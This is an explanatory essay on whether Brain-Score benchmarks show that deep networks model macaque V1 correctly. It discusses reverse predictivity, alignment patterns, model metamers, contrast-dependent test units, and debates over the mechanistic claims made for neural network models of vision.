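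V1 has neurons much like these two units, since simple cells with opposite phases respond to opposite contrasts. But Thobani and colleagues did not test macaque V1. They used recordings from six visual areas in 31 mice, with 118 stimuli, and an approximate version of zippering again did better than regression. They also used human fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs in seven areas, including V1. Ridge regression did best on the human data, perhaps because each voxel averages over too many neurons for the nonlinearity to show.

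In all three populations, matching individual units was worse than regression both at predicting other individuals and at separating areas, so the strictest measure may not be the most trustworthy. If a network gets a low V1 score under unit matching, a second monkey might too. This evidence is limited, though, because some of it comes from voxels rather than neurons, and in the mouse recordings a neuron's closest counterpart in another animal may have been missing from the sample.

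### Predicting the network from the brain

Neural responses from two animals should also predict each other about equally well, so Thobani and colleagues ran their regressions in both directions. For areas beyond V1, predicting the network from the brain separated the models much more clearly than predicting the brain from the network.

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) made the second direction a separate measure, using recordings from macaque IT. The monkeys saw 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and 300 drawings, outlines and other variations, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that March.

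The best networks explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons, but many of their units could not be predicted from the neurons. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. Muzellec and Kar therefore argue that the asymmetry is a real mismatch and not a side effect of recording from few neurons. The mismatched units seem to matter less for human-like behaviour. *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, a related abstract, reports that the best-predicted tenth of units was more accurate than the worst-predicted tenth at predicting how well people and macaques distinguished objects.

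When the two researchers added the measure to Brain-Score in February 2026, AlexNet scored 0.10 in a trial run, against a ceiling of 0.88. The ceiling depends on how reliable the neurons are as predictors, because the network's responses have no noise.

The same test in V1 would have to account for the location of receptive fields. IT neurons respond to large parts of the image, but a V1 neuron near the centre of gaze responds to an area only about a degree across. If the recorded neurons all respond to one small patch of the visual field, their responses cannot predict those of a model unit that responds to another patch, even if the unit's tuning is exactly like that of a V1 neuron. Experimenters would have to restrict the test to units that respond to the same patch, as Marques and colleagues did for the property scores, and include enough neurons to cover the range of orientations, frequencies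 and phases.

### Comparing V1 with its neighbours

A good model of V1 should not predict later areas as well as it predicts V1, because those areas respond to more complicated features. To test models this way, Höfling and colleagues used one person's V1 to predict V1 and 18 other visual areas in another person, which gave 19 scores, called an alignment pattern. They then did the same with a network layer in place of the first person's V1, and correlated the two patterns.

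These patterns were stable from person to person and differed between areas. For V1, V2, V3 and three other areas, they also resembled the density of the physical connections between areas, measured in brain scans of 1,065 other people. No network's pattern matched the brain's as well as people's patterns matched one another. The V-JEPA 2 networks had the highest scores overall but poor alignment patterns, and the extra test ruled them out for most areas.

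A correlation detects when a model predicts the areas in the wrong order, but it is less sensitive to how quickly the scores fall. This invented example with three areas shows the difference:

| Predictor | Score in V1 | Score in V2 | Score in V4 | Correlation with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
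| Model C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −1.00 |

Model B predicts V4 almost as well as V1, which a V1 model should not do, but its correlation is still 0.90. Model A has a perfect correlation although all its scores are half the brain's. The pattern is therefore useful only alongside the ordinary score, which is how Höfling and colleagues use it.

### How much of this applies to macaque V1?

None of the four repairs has a published result for single neurons in macaque V1. The table lists the data behind each one and the main thing a V1 version would need.

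| Repair | Data | Needed for macaque V1 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroAI Turing Test | Mainly macaque IT | More than two animals that saw the same images |
| Inter-animal transforms | Simulated networks, mouse recordings, human fMRI including V1 | Many neurons from each of several animals |
| Reverse predictivity | Macaque IT | Neurons and units in the same part of the visual field |
| Alignment patterns | Human fMRI including V1 | The same images in several areas |

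The Brain-Score recordings can't provide alignment patterns, because V1 and V2 are the only areas they cover with the same images, and a correlation between two pairs of numbers is always 1 or −1. The recordings by Bao and colleagues from V1, V2 and V4 would be a small start.

Two general lessons probably carry over, because they come from the methods and not from the brain area. One is to run the regression in both directions, and the other is to measure what another animal would score.

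### Do many tests together solve the problem?

The defence of Brain-Score's approach is that no single test has to identify the right model. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* argues that science works by ruling models out, so researchers should use more measures and more varied data. It also cites the contravariance principle, under which a system has fewer ways to meet a harder set of demands.

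Combining tests can rule out wrong models if the tests are different enough. Suppose a wrong model has an even chance of passing each of seven tests. One wrong model in 128 passes all seven if the results are independent, but half pass if the tests all measure the same thing. The V1 evidence is encouraging because, in Marques and colleagues' tests, scores for properties in different groups were only weakly related, and combining the properties excluded models that would have passed on any single property.

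However, averaging the scores loses much of this power. A model with perfect scores on six of the seven property groups and zero on surround suppression would plainly be an incorrect model of V1, yet its composite would be 0.86, higher than the 0.81 of the best network in 2021. To use the tests as the defence describes, Brain-Score would have to set a pass mark for each test and report which ones a model fails.

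The position paper also addresses the worry that researchers will raise the scores without improving the models. It points out that scores on many benchmarks have levelled off or fallen, and that simple changes to a model do not produce a perfect match. This is less reassuring for V1, where the VOneBlock raised a ResNet50's property score partly because its filters came from the same kinds of measurement that the benchmark uses.

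Different measures also agree less well in V1 than the position paper suggests they generally do. It cites the 2019 comparison of VGG-19 with Gabor filters as a case in which interpretable features fell short. Better hand-built models, such as the steerable pyramid, later reversed that result. Correcting the conclusion required a better rival model, since more benchmarks on VGG-19 and the original filter bank would not have done so.

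More tests also help only if some of them give different results for different mechanisms. Pan and colleagues found that changing the contrast of a grating reveals whether suppression is subtractive or divisive. Adding more textures to a regression benchmark will not reveal this if both kinds of model predict the textures equally well. Han and colleagues recommend experiments with stimuli designed to distinguish particular architectures. For example, they suggest testing whether distant parts of an image interact, to distinguish local connections from dense ones. Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues, in *Beyond neural predictivity*, take a similar approach to later visual areas by testing how well responses tolerate changes in an object's size.

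V1 is unusually well suited to such tests because physiologists have already done many of them on real neurons. Brain-Score includes the size experiment at only one contrast, although Cavanaugh and colleagues published measurements at several contrasts in 2002. Adding those measurements would distinguish the current models of V1 better than adding another set of textures would.

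## What does a high score show about the network's internal computation?

A high V1 score shows that a network responds like V1 to the benchmark's images. It is only weak evidence that the network computes those responses the way V1 does, because different computations can produce similar responses to a limited set of images. Brain-Score's creators originally suggested more, describing a platform that scores a network on "how similar it is to the brain's mechanisms for core object recognition" (quoted in Biscione, Montero and colleagues, *MindSet*, 2024).

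A model that computes what V1 computes will predict V1's responses, but a model that predicts them may compute something different. A high score is stronger evidence that a model is correct when fewer wrong models score highly. Suppose 90% of correct models and 60% of wrong ones would score highly. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance that a high-scoring model is correct at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If only 10% of wrong models scored highly, the chance would be 90%.

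### Two units with the same tuning

Take two artificial units. Unit A has a filter whose output falls off as cos⁴θ when a grating turns by an angle θ from the preferred orientation, and it passes that output on unchanged. Unit B has a less selective filter, tuned as cos²θ, and squares the output. Both set negative outputs to zero. For a grating of contrast c, with its stripes in the best position for the filter, the responses are

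A = c · cos⁴θ

B = (c · cos²θ)² = c² · cos⁴θ

At full contrast, where c = 1, the two units have identical tuning curves. Both respond with 1, ¼, 0 and ¼ at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, so both have a circular variance of 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33. Both also have a half-bandwidth of 23.5°, the median that Ringach and colleagues measured in macaques. If the filters are Gabors with round windows, A's window must be about 1.4 times as wide as B's to give the same orientation tuning, and their spatial frequency tuning then matches too.

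The units come apart when the contrast changes or when two gratings overlap:

| Stimulus | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred orientation, full contrast | 1 | 1 |
| 45° away, full contrast | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Preferred orientation, half contrast | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 45° away, half contrast | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| The two half-contrast gratings overlaid | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Doubling the contrast doubles A's response and quadruples B's. A's response to the overlaid gratings is the sum of its responses to each one alone. B's response to the overlaid gratings is 80% larger than the sum of its separate responses, because squaring a total adds a cross term (here 2 × 0.5 × 0.25). If the light and dark stripes of the second grating swap places, A's response to the pair falls to 0.38 and B's to 0.06.

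The difference also affects later units that take these units as input. If a later unit adds up four copies of A whose stripes are spaced a quarter of a cycle apart, the total swings between 1 and 1.41 as a grating drifts past. With four copies of B, the total stays at exactly 1, because the later unit is then the energy model of a complex cell.

### Which benchmarks would separate them?

Brain-Score's orientation and spatial frequency scores would not distinguish A from B, because they compare tuning without varying the contrast. The F1/F0 ratio is 1.57 for A and 1.70 for B, so both count as simple cells. The size experiment gives weak evidence of a difference, since A's grating summation field is about 1.3 times as wide as B's. But V1 neurons differ from one another by much more than that, so a histogram of sizes would not reveal the difference.

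Neural predictivity would change only slightly, if at all. Suppose a neuron responds to four images with 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a model unit squares these values to give 0, 1, 4 and 9. Their responses still have a correlation of 0.96. A loss of 0.04 is hard to detect when the standard error for one neuron, in one fold of the V1 benchmark, is about 0.14. The regression can also use other units to make up part of the loss.

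A stricter similarity measure doesn't help if the stimuli stay the same. *How can a neural network be like the brain?*, an essay on the blog xCorr, describes a family of measures that Williams and colleagues proposed in 2021. With the brain's responses in a table X and the network's in a table Y, the distance is

d = min ‖X − YT‖ over all transformations T in a chosen set

The set can contain every linear transformation, only rotations and reflections, or only rearrangements of the units. The last option is the strictest, because it requires a one-to-one match between units. But a layer of A units and a layer of B units give identical tables for full-contrast gratings, so the distance between them is zero even under the strictest option.

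Showing one grating at two contrasts would be enough to tell the two kinds of unit apart. The transforms of Thobani and colleagues might also help, because they can identify a population's activation function, which is applied after the weighted sum. But they also need stimuli to which the two kinds of unit respond differently.

### What each score supports

We can reasonably infer from a high property score that the layer has a suitable range of filters for the stimuli tested and at the assigned field of view. A high predictivity score suggests that the layer keeps the information in V1's average responses to images of the same kind. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to predict V1's response to another texture.

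Several questions about the computation stay open even when both scores are high:

| Question | Why the scores leave it open | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit: which operations, in which order? | Units such as A and B can score alike | Contrast series and overlaid gratings |
| Connectivity: what connects to what? | Feedforward networks show surround suppression without V1's lateral and feedback connections | Cutting the same connection in the animal and in the model |
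| Dynamics: how does the response unfold? | The benchmark averages spikes over 100 milliseconds | Responses at each moment after the image appears |
| Role: what do later stages do with the response? | Both scores stop at one layer | Removing units and measuring the effect further on |
| Untested stimuli: does the match extend to them? | The fit covers one kind of image | Images on which rival models disagree |

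For IT, a later visual area than V1, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with human responses to 62 images of objects in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*. After training and fitting to the brain data, all nine predicted the responses about equally well, so the score gave little indication of which architecture was closest to the brain's.

The xCorr essay calls for a score based on intervention, in which a virtual lesion in a network predicts the effect of a real lesion in a brain, and says that none exists yet. V1 would be a good place to start, because Nurminen and colleagues found that near-surround suppression almost vanished when they silenced the fibres from V2. One could cut the feedback in a recurrent model and check whether suppression falls at the same grating sizes. A purely feedforward network can't be tested this way, however well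 it predicts the neurons, because it has no feedback to cut.

### Reading the network directly

Researchers can study how a network computes without comparing it to a brain, because they can inspect all its weights and switch off ("ablate") any unit to see what changes. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues took this approach in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*. They studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network from Google that won the 2014 ImageNet competition, and sorted the roughly 1,000 units in its first five layers into families by what the units respond to and how they are wired.

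Most first-layer units are Gabor filters or respond to colour contrast. The second layer contains units that the group called complex Gabors, after complex cells. These units prefer stripes of one orientation but tolerate shifts in the stripes' position. Their weights show that each unit gets this tolerance by adding up several first-layer Gabors with the same orientation but different phases.

A tuning comparison could easily miss the difference between InceptionV1's complex Gabor units and the energy model. InceptionV1 rectifies its filter outputs without squaring them, so a complex Gabor unit resembles the sum of four A units more than it resembles the energy model. As a grating drifts past, the sum of A units rises and falls four times per cycle, while the energy model's output stays constant. Neither output varies at the drift frequency itself, so F1/F0 is 0 for both.

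A few layers into InceptionV1, the group also found units that each respond to an arc of a particular orientation. Each unit has positive weights from earlier line and curve units whose preferred orientations match the arc at each point, and negative weights from units that prefer the opposite curvature. Curve units for other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated. In a follow-up called *Curve Circuits*, Nick Cammarata, Olah and others tested this account by setting the weights of a small network by hand according to the rules they had inferred, and the network detected curves.

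A brain comparison could have shown that this layer predicts V2 or V4 to some degree, but not that the curve units are inhibited by the opposite curvature or that the same wiring rule applies at every orientation. The nearest equivalent in the V1 literature is Pan and colleagues' work, which traced surround suppression to first-layer inputs of opposite sign.

Reading a network's weights is slow, some units are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things, and ablating a unit can give misleading results when other units compensate. The more important limit is that a circuit found in InceptionV1 becomes evidence about cortex only when someone uses it to predict a new result in an animal.

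Small data-driven models may make the internal computation easier to study. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes how researchers compressed models of single V4 neurons until people could examine their internal workings. The models had similar early filters but combined them in different ways. The researchers worked out how one model neuron detected dots and proposed a circuit hypothesis that physiologists can test. Models of V1 neurons also compressed well, which is consistent with Du and colleagues' minimodels.

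### Images that a layer cannot tell apart

Two different images are metamers for a system if it responds to both in the same way. For example, unit A responds with 0.63 both to the overlaid gratings and to a single grating of the preferred orientation with a contrast of 0.63. These images are not metamers for unit B, which responds with 0.56 to the overlaid gratings and 0.39 to the single grating. Metamers show what information a system discards, and two systems that compute the same thing must discard the same information.

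Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They took a natural image x and a chosen layer with responses f(x), started from noise, and adjusted the pixels of a new image x′ to minimise

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

When a new image produces nearly the same responses in one layer as the original image, it also produces similar responses in every later layer, and the network gives both images the same label. Feather and colleagues then asked people to name what the new images showed.

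People could usually recognise metamers from early layers, but recognition fell with depth. Many metamers from late layers were unrecognisable to people, although the network responded to them as it did to photographs. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so each network discards some information in its own way. Training without labels did not remove the problem. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still did worse than the network. The standard brain benchmarks did not predict which networks would produce more recognisable metamers.

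The good result for early layers is weak support for networks as models of V1. VGG-19's first layer produces about 21 responses for every number in the input image, so an image that matches all of them can differ little from the original. Almost any early layer that preserves detail would pass the test, whether or not it works like V1. V1 discards some information, such as the exact position of stripes within a complex cell's receptive field, and asking people to name objects cannot show whether a network's layer discards the same information. A V1 version of the test would show a monkey pairs of early-layer metamers and check whether its V1 neurons respond the same way to both images in each pair.

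Choosing stimuli this way would also strengthen the test proposed in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, because matching another animal on easy stimuli is a low standard.

### Bowers and the defenders of benchmarks

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) made the broadest criticism of inferences from benchmarks. They argued that the case for networks as the best models of human vision rests on how well networks classify images, predict people's errors and predict brain signals. Most of the data sets behind these results come from studies that didn't manipulate a variable to test a hypothesis, so a model can predict well for the wrong reason. They also reviewed many psychological experiments and concluded that networks explain almost none of the results.

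Their standard example is texture and shape. An object's shape and texture are correlated in photographs, so a network that relies on texture may predict the responses of a brain area that responds to shape. Biscione and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, cite a similar result from Brain-Score, in which image backgrounds drove most of the predictions for V4 and IT. In V1, a confound can be as simple as brightness. In one of Leutenegger's fMRI comparisons, each photograph's average brightness matched human V1 as well as the best network did.

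The critique by Bowers and colleagues applies more to V1 predictivity scores than to V1 property scores, although even the images used for predictivity contrast textures with matched noise. Property scores come from experiments that vary one thing at a time, such as the orientation of a grating or the size of a patch, but these experiments cover too few manipulations.

In a commentary published with the article, members of the Brain-Score group objected that Bowers and colleagues offered no alternative model, avoided public platforms for comparing models, and favoured a separate model for each phenomenon. They argued that if a psychological finding matters, researchers should turn it into a benchmark and run every model on it. This proposal is a fair reply to the complaint that benchmarks are too narrow, and Brain-Score has acted on the proposal. Biscione and colleagues note that the platform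 now has benchmarks based on psychological experiments, including three that their own toolbox covers.

It is a weaker answer to questions about mechanism, partly because the two sides define "mechanism" differently. When Schrimpf and colleagues called for "neurally mechanistic" models in 2020, they meant models that meet the platform's own rules and have internal parts that correspond to neurons and brain areas. Cao and Yamins (2021) defended this usage on philosophical grounds in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. They argue that a network can be a mechanistic model if it is detailed enough to run and its parts map onto the brain by the same kind of mapping that links one animal's brain to another's. The mapping can't require identical wiring, because wiring differs even between monkeys.

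That is a sensible definition of a type of model. Units A and B both satisfy it because each takes an image and returns a response that one can compare with a neuron's. But at most one of them can be right about a neuron whose response quadruples when contrast doubles. A network can therefore be mechanistic in this sense and still explain the neuron incorrectly.

In their response to the commentaries, Bowers and colleagues reported wide agreement that psychology should help in building better models and that networks will play an important part. They still disagreed with their critics about what models are for and how to judge whether a model corresponds to human vision. They also blamed marketing hype for many unjustified claims.

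### A test of size tolerance

Rodríguez and colleagues show what a test of mechanism can add, though in V4 and IT rather than V1. They modernised HMAX by replacing its fixed Gabor filters with learned ones and adding more layers, but kept the stages that pool over neighbouring sizes. An ordinary convolutional network has no such stage and must learn from examples to tolerate changes in size. The new HMAX and the ordinary networks scored about the same on the standard IT benchmark.

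The researchers then fitted the regression to neural responses at one object size and tested its predictions at others. The ordinary networks' scores dropped substantially, while HMAX's held up. HMAX also matched people at recognising an unfamiliar Korean character at a new size after a single example. Finally, the researchers tested the models with an experiment first done on V4 neurons, whose preference for a particular curve stays stable as the shape grows or shrinks. On a measure where 0 means no change with size, the median was 0.08 for HMAX, 0.16 for a vision transformer, 0.61 for AlexNet and 0.75 for ResNet-18. HMAX was the only model whose units did not differ significantly from the V4 neurons.

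So the standard benchmark missed a large difference between models. The cause is less certain than the paper's argument for built-in pooling implies, because HMAX's training had an extra term:

loss = classification loss + 0.1 × scale loss

The scale loss grows with the difference between the network's pooled responses to the same image at two neighbouring sizes. During training, these sizes ranged from 0.49 to 2 times the normal size. The ImageNet test used images from 0.50 to 1.41 times the normal size, so it stayed within the range for which training had rewarded stable responses. The paper describes HMAX as trained at a single scale, which is true of its ordinary image preparation but not of the scale loss. AlexNet and the others were standard networks pretrained without this loss. Training a ResNet with the same loss, or HMAX without it, would show how much the pooling stages contribute.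 The results come from one training run.

Researchers could easily apply the method to V1 by varying contrast instead of size. They would fit the regression at full contrast and test it at half contrast. If a neuron works like unit A and the model has only B units, the regression would fit perfectly at full contrast but predict a response of 0.25 at half contrast, where the neuron gives 0.50.

*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* proposes stimuli of this kind to test for well-known phenomena of early vision. The researchers ran the test on a classical model with parameters measured in human observers and on two networks with a similar architecture, one trained to judge image quality as people do and the other to divide images into regions.

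### Grouping

Another demanding test is Gestalt effects, in which people see separate elements as one figure because the elements lie close together, line up or enclose a space. These effects matter for V1 because they involve interactions over distances much larger than one receptive field.

The MindSet toolbox has stimuli for 30 psychological findings, and Biscione and colleagues tried nine of the experiments on 15 networks. One of the findings is the tilt illusion, in which people misjudge the orientation of a grating when a differently oriented one surrounds it. To test a network for the illusion, the experimenter trains a simple decoder to read a grating's orientation from the network's activity, using gratings that produce no illusion. The experimenter then adds the surround and checks whether the decoder's estimates shift as people's do. A network can match V1's histogram of preferred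 orientations and still show no shift, or a shift in the wrong direction.

Results on grouping so far are mixed. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested more than 1,000 networks on objects drawn as fragments of their outlines. People recognised the objects well even with few fragments, while most networks did little better than chance. Networks trained on billions of images came closer to human performance. Schrimpf, a founder of Brain-Score, is one of the paper's authors, so the two camps may have moved closer in practice than their exchange implies.

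The training method may also matter. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) found behaviour consistent with closure, proximity and continuity in networks trained to fill in missing parts of images or to match images with captions. The paper describes the link between this behaviour and sensitivity to global structure as correlational. On the battery of grouping tests in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), accuracy diverged from similarity to people, so a network that answers correctly may still not group as people do.

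Recordings from monkeys suggest a reason to run such tests on V1 models in particular. In *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures* (2026), neurons in V1 and V4 responded more to an image element when it belonged to a figure than when it belonged to the background. This held for every grouping cue tested except symmetry, even when the figure was irrelevant to the monkey's task. The effect was stronger in V4, and the researchers propose that it begins in higher areas and reaches V1 through feedback. An early layer of a feedforward network has no feedback, and each of its units responds to only a small part of the image. If the grouping cue lies outside that part, the layer could match every V1 histogram in Brain-Score and still respond identically to the same edge in a figure and in the background.
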